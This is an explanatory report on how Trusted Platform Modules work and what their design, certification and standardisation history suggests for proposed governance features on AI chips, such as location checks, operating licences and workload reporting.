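# The Trusted Platform Module as a precedent for certified governance features on AI chips

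## What a Trusted Platform Module does

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a standard security component that stores cryptographic keys, records what software a computer has started, and signs statements about that record. Nearly every new PC contains one, and Windows 11 requires it. Manufacturers have shipped TPMs since 2003, all built to a specification from the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry consortium. The TCG's *TPM 2.0 Library* reached version 185 in March 2026.

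People who work on AI governance are interested in the TPM because they want AI chips to have something similar, called an on-chip governance feature. This function would report or limit a chip's location, user or workload, so that a government could enforce a rule or a company could show that it kept a promise. The TPM has already been through much of what such a feature would face. Rival firms had to agree on a design, laboratories had to certify it, and attackers took it apart. The TPM does less than its name suggests, so it helps to know exactly what it does before using its history as a guide.

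### Inside the component

A TPM's memory is separate from that of the computer it reports on (the host), and the host can reach the TPM only by sending commands across a defined interface. The architecture volume of the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) lists a TPM's parts: a random number generator, a key generator, engines for hashing, encrypting and signing, and two kinds of memory. The volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, holds the keys in current use and the platform configuration registers (PCRs), which carry the record of what software has started. The non-volatile memory holds some counters and a few secret random numbers called seeds, from which the TPM derives its most important keys.

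A TPM has little storage space, so most keys are stored outside it. The TPM encrypts a key before releasing it, ordinary software keeps the encrypted copy on disk, and the TPM decrypts it when a program needs it. Someone with access to the disk can't read the key but can still delete it. The seeds never leave the TPM. When a computer changes hands, the new owner can have the TPM replace its storage seed, which immediately disables every key that depended on the old one.

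The TPM derives its endorsement key, a key pair unique to that TPM, from one of the seeds. It keeps the private key inside and can share the public key with anyone. Any program can generate a key pair and claim that it belongs to a TPM, so the manufacturer signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine device. Trusting a TPM therefore requires trusting its manufacturer. The certificate covers only this one key and is separate from laboratory certification of a whole chip design.

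### Measuring software at start-up

Measuring a piece of software means computing its hash, a short, fixed-length fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the software changes. The host PC measures its own software when it powers on. A small piece of code runs first, measures the next piece, sends the hash to the TPM and only then starts that piece, which does the same for the next, and so on up to the operating system.

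The hashes go into the PCRs. A TPM has between eight and twenty-four of these registers, according to *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024), a guide for makers of routers and similar equipment. Each register holds only one hash value but may have to account for dozens or even thousands of measurements. By convention, PCR 0 covers the firmware (the built-in software that starts the machine), PCR 4 covers the program that loads the operating system, and PCR 7 covers the keys and settings that determine which loaders the firmware will accept.

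No software can write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only "extend" the register, and the TPM then applies this rule:

$$\text{new value} = H(\text{old value} \,\|\, \text{measurement})$$

Here H is the hash function, and the double bar means that the TPM joins the two strings end to end before hashing them. Real values are usually 64 hexadecimal digits long, so this example uses a toy H that multiplies the old value by 3, adds the measurement, and keeps the remainder after division by 101.

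The register starts at 0. The first code measures the main firmware and gets 12, so the register becomes 3 × 0 + 12 = 12. The main firmware then measures a driver and gets 45, so the register becomes 3 × 12 + 45 = 81. Anyone who knows the approved firmware and driver can calculate that the register should hold 81.

Reversing the two measurements changes the register's final value. The register first holds 45, and the next step gives 3 × 45 + 12 = 147, which leaves a remainder of 46. Order also matters with a real hash, where H(H(0‖a)‖b) and H(H(0‖b)‖a) differ. The order is worth preserving because a measurement can be trusted only if the code that took it was sound. A driver that started before the firmware was measured could have falsified the firmware's measurement.

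If an attacker alters the driver so that it measures 50, the register ends at 3 × 12 + 50 = 86. The altered driver cannot prevent this, because the firmware records the measurement before starting it. Once the driver is running, though, it can extend the register again with a made-up measurement of 25. The toy H then gives 3 × 86 + 25 = 283, which leaves 81, the approved value. A real hash function such as SHA-256 prevents this, because nobody knows how to find a measurement that brings a register to a chosen value except by guessing among some 2²⁵⁶ possibilities.

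The only other way to change a PCR is to reset it. Restarting the computer returns the registers to their starting values, but it also reruns the first measuring code, which starts a new record. Some processors can also reset a few designated registers without a reboot, through a special sequence that starts a new chain of measurements. Fedorkow and colleagues state that all of this depends on there being no way to reset the registers without going back through the measuring code. In *Not Discrete Enough*, Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025) violated that condition on two PCs with brief physical access.

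The TPM also depends on the first measuring code, which is outside the TPM. Nothing runs before this code, so nothing can measure it. If someone replaces it with a version that submits the hash of the original, the TPM will sign a false history with a valid signature. The TPM's supplier cannot prevent this, so the computer's maker has to protect the code, for example by putting it in memory that nobody can rewrite.

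### Sealing

Sealing means encrypting data so that the TPM releases it only when chosen PCRs hold chosen values. The best-known use is BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows. Werling and colleagues describe BitLocker's default configuration, in which the TPM seals the disk key against PCR 7 and PCR 11. If the machine starts with the expected settings and a loader from the expected signer, PCR 7 has the correct value, the TPM releases the key, and Windows starts without asking for a password. If a thief starts a different operating system, the TPM does not release the key and the disk stays unreadable.

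The TPM releases the disk key to Windows only if PCR 11 still holds its starting value, zero. Windows extends PCR 11 as soon as it has the key. The PCR cannot return to zero during that session, so no program that runs later in the session can obtain the key by the same request.

If the owner legitimately alters something that a sealed key depends on, the register values change and the TPM withholds the key, just as it would after an attack. Anyone who seals data therefore needs another way to recover it, or must reseal it with each planned change.

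### Remote attestation

A remote party cannot read a computer's PCRs directly, and it has no reason to trust the software's report of them, since that software may be what is in doubt. Remote attestation solves this problem with a statement signed by the TPM.

The TPM first needs a suitable signing key. The endorsement key would be an awkward choice because it is unique and permanent. If a laptop signed with it everywhere, recipients could pool their records and track the owner. The TPM therefore generates a separate attestation key, which an outside authority certifies. The authority checks the maker's certificate for the endorsement key, then encrypts a secret challenge that the TPM can return only if it holds both the endorsement key and the new attestation key. If the TPM replies correctly, the authority issues a certificate for the attestation key, which need not reveal which TPM the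 key belongs to. Routers have no privacy to protect, so Fedorkow and colleagues have the maker certify the attestation key directly at the factory, with the device's serial number in the certificate. AI chips in a data centre are more like routers than laptops in this respect, although their owners may have commercial secrets to keep.

A company may want to know whether a router on its network runs approved software. The company's server, called the verifier, picks a fresh random number and sends it to the router with a list of PCRs to report. The router's TPM combines those PCR values with the random number and signs them with the attestation key, producing a quote.

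Malicious software on the router can request a quote, but it cannot get the TPM to sign a forged one. Every statement that a TPM generates about itself begins with a fixed header, and the TPM will not use an attestation key to sign outside data that begins with that header.

The router sends back the quote, the certificates and an event log, which lists every measurement since start-up with a note of what each one was. The verifier then works through a series of checks:

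1. Does the attestation key's certificate lead, signature by signature, to a maker the verifier trusts, and does that key's signature on the quote hold?
2. Does the quote contain the random number just sent? If it doesn't, the router may be replaying an old quote from a time when its software was clean.
3. Does the log add up to the signed PCR values? In the toy example, a log that lists 12 and then 45 must give 81.
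4. Does each measurement that matters appear on a list of known good values?
5. Did the answer arrive soon enough to count as current?

If any check fails, the verifier should not trust the router. The attestation procedure does not prescribe a response, so the company sets its own policy, which might be to raise an alarm, quarantine the router or do nothing.

The log does not need its own signature, because the third check detects tampering. An altered log no longer produces the signed PCR value. The fourth check requires much of the practical work, because somebody, usually the software's supplier, must publish signed reference values for every approved release. This is manageable for early start-up code, because the same pieces run in the same order each time and produce one correct PCR value. An operating system loads its parts in varying order, so there may be no single correct value,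 and the verifier has to judge the log entry by entry.

Even when every signature is genuine, a compromised router could cheat by forwarding the random number to a healthy router and returning that router's quote as its own. Fedorkow and colleagues guard against this with two certificates that carry the same serial number, one for the key that secures the connection and one for the key that signs the quote. The verifier can then check whether both keys belong to the same device.

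Their procedure covers what a device loaded at start-up. They leave continuous checking of running programs to other work and put geographic location out of scope. An intruder who exploits a flaw in approved software an hour after start-up may leave every PCR unchanged. The same limit would apply to an AI chip that attested its firmware the way a TPM does. The quote would show which firmware had started, but it would be evidence of the chip's location or workload only if that firmware could determine them reliably.

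### Reporting and enforcing

The TCG's design allows a computer to enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately. The TPM receives hashes and answers commands. It does not inspect programs or control whether the processor runs the next instruction. If a user starts a modified operating system, that system runs, and the PCRs hold different values.

Secure Boot, a feature of PC firmware, blocks unapproved software from starting. The firmware checks the signature on a loader before running it. People often confuse Secure Boot with the TPM, partly because they work together, with the TPM recording which Secure Boot rules the firmware enforced.

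A TPM has only indirect leverage. It can withhold a sealed key, or a remote party can read an unsatisfactory quote and withhold a service. Both can be powerful. An encrypted disk is useless without its key, and a system that needs a sealed key to start will in effect not start without it. But both work only on someone who needs what the key or the remote party controls. A user who wipes the disk, installs another operating system and never connects to the company network loses nothing by having the wrong PCR values.

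The TPM has no mechanism to stop or slow a machine, which is probably the most consequential fact about it for an on-chip governance feature. An operator who already has the chips, models and electricity could leave a challenge unanswered. A regulator might learn something from the missing answer and could treat it as a violation, but the chips would keep computing. A designer who wants them to stop or slow down has to add such a mechanism or make something the operator needs depend on a satisfactory answer.

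### Discrete, firmware and virtual TPMs

The specification defines the commands and their results but does not prescribe the hardware. Three arrangements matter here, and they differ in where they store the secrets.

A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the computer's motherboard, with its own processor and memory. It stores its seeds, counters and other persistent state inside its package, which many manufacturers harden against physical tampering. Its weak point is the bus that carries commands and responses across the board, because someone who opens the case can reach it.

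A firmware TPM is protected code that runs inside the main processor or chipset. AMD and Intel run theirs on a small security processor inside the main chip, while Qualcomm uses an isolated mode of the main processor cores. This design has no exposed bus between the processor and the TPM and may cost less than a separate chip, and most of the industry has adopted it. The difficulty is persistent storage. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) explains that AMD's and Intel's firmware TPMs have no dedicated storage on the chip, so they keep their persistent state in the board's flash memory, next to the start-up firmware. That state is encrypted and protected against alteration under keys unique to the device.

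Encryption stops a thief from reading that state, but not from copying it and restoring the old copy later. The state includes a count of wrong guesses. By default, Windows has the TPM lock after 32 failed PIN attempts and then allow one more every ten minutes. An attacker who could restore an older copy would also restore its lower count, and so avoid the lockout. A firmware TPM therefore also needs a way to tell the newest copy from an older one.

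A virtual TPM is implemented in software and has no hardware of its own. Cloud companies run many virtual machines on one physical computer under a supervising program, the hypervisor, which can give each machine a virtual TPM. Its secrets are in memory that the virtual machine cannot reach, and its lasting state is in storage that the host manages. A virtual TPM takes the same commands as a physical one and produces quotes that look the same, but anyone who accepts those quotes is relying on the company that runs the host.

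## Deciding what an AI chip feature must do and whom it must resist

Most proposed AI chip features go beyond recording start-up software, which is what a TPM does. Aarne, Fist and Withers made a detailed early case for such features in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They thought export control was an especially promising first use. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

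Catching smugglers requires knowing where a chip is, while checking a promise about AI training requires knowing what the chip has computed, which is harder. The designer has to choose the feature's job first, because that choice determines who will want to break the feature and how hard they will try.

### Location verification

A regulator or chipmaker sets up servers in known places, called landmarks. A landmark sends the chip a random challenge over the internet, the chip signs it with a private key that no other chip has, and the landmark times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time *t* puts a ceiling on the distance *d*:

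$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

Here *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the division by two allows for the return trip. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply after 10 milliseconds. The chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it isn't in mainland China, whose nearest point is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A reply after 30 milliseconds would only show that the chip is within 4,500 kilometres, which doesn't rule out mainland China. The check reveals only a rough distance, not what the chip is computing. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) says that chipmakers could implement country-level checks immediately.

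Real replies take longer than light would to cover the same distance because internet routes are indirect and networks get congested. A regulator who wants a more precise location can estimate distance from typical network delays and combine estimates from several landmarks, but the result is no longer guaranteed by the speed of light. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone with a private fibre line or a satellite link can reply faster than the estimate assumes, which makes a chip look closer than it is. Delaying the reply is less useful to a smuggler because the regulator can assume the worst about any chip it cannot locate.

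The private key is a more serious weakness. An owner who extracts it can load it into a device in an approved country, which will then respond to location checks in place of the smuggled chip. Location verification therefore requires the chip to keep its private key secret, as a TPM must with its endorsement key, but here the person holding the hardware wants to extract the key from the chip.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports an estimate by Brass and Aarne that the landmarks would require several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's trade association had called the chip tracking proposed in a pending bill "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia representatives told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could implement it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry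 Group's Doubts* (2026).

The designer also has to decide what happens when a chip doesn't respond. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that the authorities would be alerted if a large number of chips stopped responding at once. A dozen unresponsive chips would be a weaker signal, because they might have failed or lost their connection. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues for a stricter design in which a chip must prove its location to function at all.

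### Operating licences

A licensing scheme can slow down a chip that loses contact with the licensing authority. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, explored one such scheme, called offline licensing. An authority signs a small file that allows one particular chip to do a fixed amount of work. The chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, and a meter counts down as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the chip drops to 1% of its performance until it receives a new licence.

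The meter could count operations, energy, data transfers or clock cycles, which are easy to track. At 1.5 billion cycles per second, a licence for 10¹⁵ cycles would last a little under eight days. A short licence lets the authority act quickly once it learns of a theft, but honest owners must renew more often and so have more chances to miss a renewal.

O'Gara and colleagues consider the obvious ways to cheat. The signature stops an owner from forging a licence. A device number inside the licence stops the owner from using it on a second chip. To prevent reuse on the same chip, each licence carries a higher serial number than the last, and the chip rejects old numbers. The chip must therefore store the latest number while the power is off, and firmware TPMs have the same problem with their count of wrong guesses. If an attacker can restore an older copy of the memory, the chip will accept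 a used licence again.

An attacker can also target the meter or the circuit that slows the chip, instead of the licence. Petrie had earlier proposed a firmware off-switch that relied on security hardware already in chips, but worried that a physical attack on a single point could defeat it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead puts thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks the licence independently and controls a piece of logic that the chip needs to work. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. Ansari doubts that blocks this small have room for defences against power measurement and voltage glitches, given how much area such defences take up in smart cards.

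Intel On Demand is a commercial example of this general kind of licensing. Customers must buy a licence to unlock certain features of a processor they already own. But they have little reason to attack their processors with laboratory equipment, so the scheme's success is weak evidence of how well a licence would withstand attacks by a government.

### Workload reporting

In the simplest workload report, the chip counts its operations and signs the total, much as a TPM signs its PCRs. This would fill a gap, because the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and regulators have only the developers' own figures to go by.

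A verifier learns little from one chip's total if the developer can choose which chips to report. Ansari describes a RAND calculation about BLOOM, an open language model trained with 5.8 × 10²³ operations. A developer could in theory have presented that training as 58 separate runs of 10²² operations each. The verifier therefore has to know which chips worked together. One proposal has chips authenticate their neighbours and cap the number they will connect to. O'Gara and colleagues describe an attack on this proposal in which the owner compromises a few devices and uses them to carry averaged training results between groups of chips that are supposed to be separate. The owner does not need to tamper with the thousands of other chips.

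Other reports would describe the type of work. Classifiers based on power use and network traffic have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their workloads.

The most ambitious reports would prove a specific claim, such as that a developer ran a safety test or left out a forbidden dataset, without showing the regulator the model. They depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that is meant to keep its contents hidden even from the machine's operator. A TPM only records what software runs, while MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes a TEE as also restricting what that software can do.

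### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is meant to do all of these jobs with one piece of hardware. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set the standard that there should be no technically viable way to bypass the check and keep the chip working, even by sophisticated physical tampering.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the AI chip and its memory sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, general-purpose processor, called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt it, sign statements about it or block it. Guarantee processors on many chips can pool their records and prove that a model took less than a given amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount.

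If sensors detect an intrusion, the enclosure wipes the signing keys and can also blow fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The tamper response has no connection to the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely. The guarantee processor can require a firmware update at set intervals, such as every three months, and stop the chip if none arrives. The rules it enforces could come from the chip's owner alone or from a group of states. The whole design would have to be open to inspection for rival states to trust it.

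Sending all traffic through one processor may slow the AI chip, and Ansari found no published estimate of how much. The enclosure must also let heat escape from a chip that already needs strong cooling. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the technical volume of the same project, aimed for something deployable by 2027, which now looks optimistic. *can hardware save us from software*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports about $4 million in funding and a demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024, but no active FlexHEG projects at the time of posting. Petrie and colleagues themselves expected that strong physical security could take several years and that early versions might have to compromise on it.

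### How ready the proposals are

Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms into four grades of feasibility. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no basic research, and "requires R&D" means that it is plausible but lacks a working prototype. The grades for the proposals above are:

| Mechanism | Ansari's grade |
|---|---|
| Location checks in software | Near-term |
| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
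| Licences and off-switches in hardware | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D |
| Workload classification | Deployable now with cooperative users, near-term against evasive ones |
| Proof of workload details through a TEE | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Speculative |

The grades come from a literature review, using the more cautious grade where sources disagreed, so they reflect published progress rather than test results. Even so, the measures that work today are mostly administrative, such as cloud billing records, inspections and export controls, while a treaty between rivals would depend most on unfinished hardware.

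### Three kinds of opposition

How strong the hardware has to be depends on who is attacking it. CNAS distinguishes three settings by how much attackers will spend and how much they mind being caught.

In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid getting caught. One example might be a cloud company that wants to skip some reporting. It is more likely to look for a flaw in the firmware than to open the chip, so signed firmware and a properly enforced secure boot provide much of the protection needed.

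In a covertly adversarial setting, attackers will spend substantial sums but want to avoid detection. Here the chip should be tamper-evident, meaning that an attempt to open it leaves marks that nobody can remove. CNAS considers this sufficient where inspectors can examine the hardware periodically.

In an openly adversarial setting, attackers spend very heavily and don't care whether anyone detects the tampering. A government running smuggled chips in its own facility, for example, has no reason to avoid scratching the package. The chip must therefore be tamper-proof, so that an attack destroys the secrets or the chip before the attacker gains anything.

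CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could build adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years of involved technical work. Ansari cites the same researchers' estimate that it would take another four years before enough chips in use had it. The total is five and a half to eight years from when serious work begins.

Ansari thinks that tamper evidence is the right standard even against states. A state laboratory can cut into a chip and edit its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be prohibitively expensive, and inspectors could find the traces, as nuclear inspectors look for signs of diversion. Ansari sees a greater danger in a state adding a back door during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run. The case for tamper evidence seems right for countries that have signed a treaty and let inspectors in. It doesn't apply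 to smuggling, because inspectors don't know where the chips are. An export-control feature that relies on tamper evidence can deter a legitimate buyer from cheating, but it can do little about a chip that has already disappeared.

### Is the TPM the closest precedent?

Advocates of on-chip governance point to several existing products. CNAS mentions the TPM, the iPhone's blocking of unauthorised apps, and Google's method of checking its data-centre chips. Four tests help to choose among such precedents. Rival makers should build the device to a common specification, because a rule about AI chips would cover competing firms. Outsiders should certify it, because a foreign government won't take the maker's word. It should work at scale, and it should provide evidence that a distant party who neither made nor owns it can trust.

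| | Common to rival makers | Certified by outsiders | Deployed at scale | Convinces a distant party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Yes | Yes, many models | Yes, in nearly every new PC | Yes, with a signed quote |
| Phone secure boot | No, each maker has its own | In part | Yes | Not by itself, though phone makers run separate attestation services |
| Game console | No | No public scheme | Yes | Mainly the console's own maker |
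| Hardware security module | In part: shared interfaces, separate designs | Yes | Smaller numbers, mostly in banks and data centres | Some models, in the maker's own format |

A hardware security module is a hardened box or card in which organisations keep their most valuable keys. Only the TPM passes all four tests, which is the argument for calling it the closest precedent.

The last column somewhat overstates how well the TPM does. According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, BitLocker's arrival in 2006 brought TPMs to millions of business machines, but the infrastructure for publishing reference values never materialised. Without those values, a remote party can check the signature on a quote but may have nothing to compare its contents with. The four tests also leave out resistance to the owner. A console is probably the better guide on that point, because console makers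 have spent decades trying to stop their own customers from running copied games.

### When the owner is the attacker

The owner of a laptop usually wants its TPM to work. If a thief extracts the disk key from it, the owner suffers, so the owner has good reason to install updates and look after the machine. The owner of an AI chip that reports to a regulator, however, may gain a great deal by defeating the reporting feature. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish this kind of threat from the one that motivated most earlier work on chip security, which protected users' secrets from other people.

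In a small exception on PCs, some video games use the TPM to catch cheaters, so the owner is the opponent. But an owner who beats that check gains only an unfair advantage in the game.

| | TPM in a PC | Governance feature in an AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The owner's keys and data, and a true start-up record | A true report or a working limit that somebody else relies on |
| Usual attacker | A thief or malicious software | The chip's owner, a smuggler or a state |
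| Time with the hardware | A few minutes for an intruder, longer for a thief, usually with one machine | Years, on the attacker's own premises, with spare chips to practise on |
| Value of one break | Usually one machine's data | Anything from one smuggled chip to a hidden training run |
| Number of units | Hundreds of millions | Millions |

An AI chip's owner could take a year over one attack and ruin a hundred chips along the way.

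How much an attacker gains from breaking one chip depends on the feature. An extracted location key can hide the location of only one smuggled chip, so a smuggler with 1,000 chips has to repeat the extraction 1,000 times, and the cost of each extraction matters a great deal. A limit on cluster size can fail once an attacker has compromised a few devices, because those devices can connect the rest. A flaw that an attacker can exploit through software may expose every chip of that model at almost no further cost. A designer should therefore estimate the cost of the thousandth break as well as the first.

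The small number of units helps the defender. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. There are few enough of them to track in a registry, and each sells for tens of thousands of dollars, which would pay for protection that no PC maker would put in a laptop.

### What current chips have, and reasons for caution

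Nvidia's H100 already has some of the parts a governance feature could use. It has a trusted execution environment (TEE), and Nvidia's *HCC Whitepaper v1.0* describes its chain of trust and secure boot. Nvidia fuses secret keys into the chip at the factory, and the chip can attest to its state. The chip also has counters for operations, memory use and data transfers, and hardware that encrypts traffic between it and its host computer.

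Nvidia built these features to protect cloud customers from one another and from the cloud operator's software. According to the RAND paper, as Ansari quotes it, they do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack. The counters are for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) describes current TEEs in general as also open to physical attack and dependent on an honest manufacturer. Flashbots, a research organisation that works on blockchains, considers TPMs and smart cards more secure than TEEs but too limited in performance and function for demanding work. A governance feature would have to combine a TPM's security with a connection to one of the world's fastest processors.

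Chips already sold are a further problem. CNAS suggested that a firmware update could give exported chips an early form of licence, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues that a chip without suitable firmware to begin with cannot gain such a feature later. An owner can also decline the update, unless the chip already has some way to require it.

Ansari reports several reservations held by Lennart Heim, a co-author of the RAND paper. Heim and colleagues judged that it was not yet possible to verify the details of a workload without seeing the customer's code or data. With Anderljung and Belfield, he warned that intrusive controls on computing could infringe civil liberties and that central control could entrench those who already hold power. In a paper with Sastry and others, he called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven".

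The paper with Sastry also raises a problem that stronger hardware would not solve. Each year developers need less computing to reach a given level of performance, and they can spread the work over cheaper and more scattered chips. A limit that catches dangerous training runs when a designer sets it may miss them by the time enough chips carry the feature. Designers therefore have to make the limit adjustable after the chip is sold, which gives the owner another mechanism to attack.

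## Writing a standard that rival firms will build to

Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) in January 1999, according to the *Study on the Impact of Trusted Computing on Identity and Identity Management* by FIDIS, a European research network. Commerce was moving onto the internet, and the PC's designers had given little thought to security. The new chip had to be very cheap, so the engineers put only what needed protection on it and left the rest to ordinary software.

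### From alliance to international standard

The alliance published its first full specification after two years, but companies were slow to build to it. In April 2003 the trade publication Tech Monitor reported that IBM was still the only company selling products that supported it. The TCG replaced the alliance that month and took over its specifications.

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
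|---|---|---|
| TCPA founded | January 1999 | |
| Version 1.0 | February 2001 | 2 years 1 month |
| Version 1.1b, the first in wide use | May 2002 | 1 year 3 months |
| TCG replaces the TCPA | April 2003 | 11 months |
| Version 1.2 | November 2003 | 7 months |
| ISO/IEC 11889:2009, based on version 1.2 | May 2009 | 5 years 6 months |
| Version 2.0 | April 2014 | 4 years 11 months |
| ISO/IEC 11889:2015, based on version 2.0 | December 2015 | 1 year 8 months |
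| Draft of the next ISO/IEC edition | July 2026 | 10 years 7 months |

PC makers adopted the TPM before ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, had published a standard for it. By 2005 it was hard to find a business PC without a TPM, and the first ISO/IEC edition came out four years later. An AI chip standard could likewise take effect without ISO, although a foreign government may find an international standard easier to accept than one from an American consortium.

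The TPM took six years from the founding of the alliance to reach nearly all business PCs. CNAS estimates that adequate security for AI chips would take 18 months to four years, but that covers only the technical work. Negotiations between companies could add to that time unless they happen in parallel. AI chips have fewer makers than PCs did, which should make agreement easier.

The TCG has revised its specification repeatedly since the 2015 ISO/IEC edition. That edition's replacement, *Information technology — Trusted platform module library*, reached the draft stage on 21 July 2026, but a law that cited the ISO/IEC standard today would still point to a text more than ten years old.

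### Votes and patents

The TCPA's steering committee could act only unanimously. Jim Ward of IBM, who chaired its successor, the TCG, told Tech Monitor that one or two dissenting companies could block progress, though this had rarely happened. The TCG lowered the threshold to two-thirds.

The move from TCPA to TCG also changed the patent rules. TCPA members only had to disclose patents relevant to the specification. A company could therefore reveal a patent, wait until its rivals had built the design into their products, and then demand a high price or refuse a licence. TCG members must license such patents to one another on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. They may still charge, but they can't single out a competitor for worse terms. This obligation doesn't extend to chipmakers outside the group.

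In 2003, Microsoft, HP, IBM, Intel and AMD held the top, invitation-only level of membership in the Trusted Computing Group. Today a member paying $15,000 a year gets a full vote in every working group. A member paying $7,500, or $2,500 for a small company, can put products through certification and comment on specifications but cannot vote. The top-level members still sit on the board, along with elected advisers from the level below.

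Government agencies and universities can join working groups free of charge. They can read and debate drafts but can't vote, so companies make the decisions. Participants in the Trusted Computing Group's Industry Liaison Program include ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, and Beijing University of Technology.

This suited a product that the companies expected to sell. But an AI chip maker voting on a location check may be voting for a cost that none of its customers wants to pay. Under a two-thirds rule, slightly more than a third of the votes could block a demanding requirement. A government that needs the feature would therefore do better to set by law what the chip must prove and how strongly it must resist attack, and let the companies agree on commands and formats.

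### What the standard leaves to the maker

Version 1.1b of the TPM specification left so much unspecified that chips from different suppliers needed different drivers and even had different pin layouts. Version 1.2 introduced a standard software interface and a mostly standard pin layout, so that a PC maker could change suppliers without redesigning the machine.

Version 2.0 has two layers. A common library defines every command and data structure, and a separate profile for each kind of platform, such as PCs or cars, states which of these a TPM must include. The library by itself requires little. DIN (2014), the German standards institute, quoted a clause from the draft under which a compliant TPM "need not implement the command" unless the text marks it as mandatory. The draft also recommended keys of at least 2,048 bits for chips that use RSA, but set no minimum. DIN objected that many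 kinds of TPM could conform to such a standard without offering the guarantees buyers had come to expect.

The TPM 2.0 library is permissive enough for both a mobile phone and a car's brake controller to use, so a buyer may take "conforms to TPM 2.0" to mean more than it does. A rule for AI chips that required only conformity with a library could let a maker omit a command the regulator needed. The rule should instead name a profile that makes that command mandatory.

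The TCG set out to protect against software attacks and let manufacturers compete on resistance to physical attack. The ISO/IEC draft also puts any specific strength or assurance level out of scope. A customer who wants a hardened chip must look for one with a suitable certificate, for which the TCG wrote a separate protection profile. Leaving physical security to the market made sense for PCs, but the buyer of a governance chip may prefer the weakest one available, so the standard or the law has to set a minimum for these chips.

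### Why version 2.0 broke with version 1.2

Version 1.2 was meant to work with software written for 1.1b, and maintaining that compatibility required a growing number of special cases. It also still depended on a single hash function, SHA-1, which was hard-coded throughout the design.

In 2005 cryptographers published an attack that cut the work of finding two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash by a factor of about 130,000, from about 2⁸⁰ calculations to 2⁶³. An analysis found that the attack did not apply to the way TPMs used SHA-1. But attacks on an algorithm improve over time, so the TCG began work on a successor to the TPM that could change its hash function without a new specification.

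The TCG could not simply substitute a longer hash. The designers of 1.1b had kept each data structure small enough for the chip to encrypt in a single operation with a 2,048-bit RSA key, which set a limit of 256 bytes. The chip therefore needed no symmetric encryption, the fast kind that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, and leaving it out saved money and avoided trouble with export rules. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, compared with 20 for SHA-1, so structures that had to hold the longer hashes would not have fitted. Splitting them over several RSA operations would have been too slow, and a larger RSA key would have made the chip slower and more expensive.

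Version 2.0 encrypts the data with a symmetric key and uses RSA only to encrypt that key, so the structures can be any practical size. Every structure that contains a hash also needs a label identifying the algorithm. Software written for the old fixed layout could not read the new one.

Once the new version was no longer compatible with TPM 1.2, the working group made many other changes. It replaced several ways of authorising a command with a single scheme, and gave the chip three separate hierarchies of keys instead of one. The project had begun as an effort to replace a hash function, and it took about nine years and ended in a redesign of the standard.

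An AI chip standard could avoid part of this problem by labelling whatever is likely to become outdated, such as cryptographic algorithms. The way a chip counts its operations may become outdated even sooner. Eight-bit and sixteen-bit arithmetic, for example, do different amounts of work per operation, so a report that gives only a total will be hard to interpret once chips use a new number format.

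### Germany objects and China builds its own

The TCG wrote version 2.0 itself and took it to ISO through the procedure for publicly available specifications, in which countries vote on a finished text from an outside body. In October 2014 Germany asked for the draft to be withdrawn. Its standards body, DIN, complained that the fast procedure left too little time for proper consultation on a document much more complex than its predecessor, and that the TCG had not given critical comments due consideration. It objected to the design because it took control of the TPM away from the computer's owner. DIN proposed a platform profile that would restore the old guarantees, and a published protection profile as the basis for certification.

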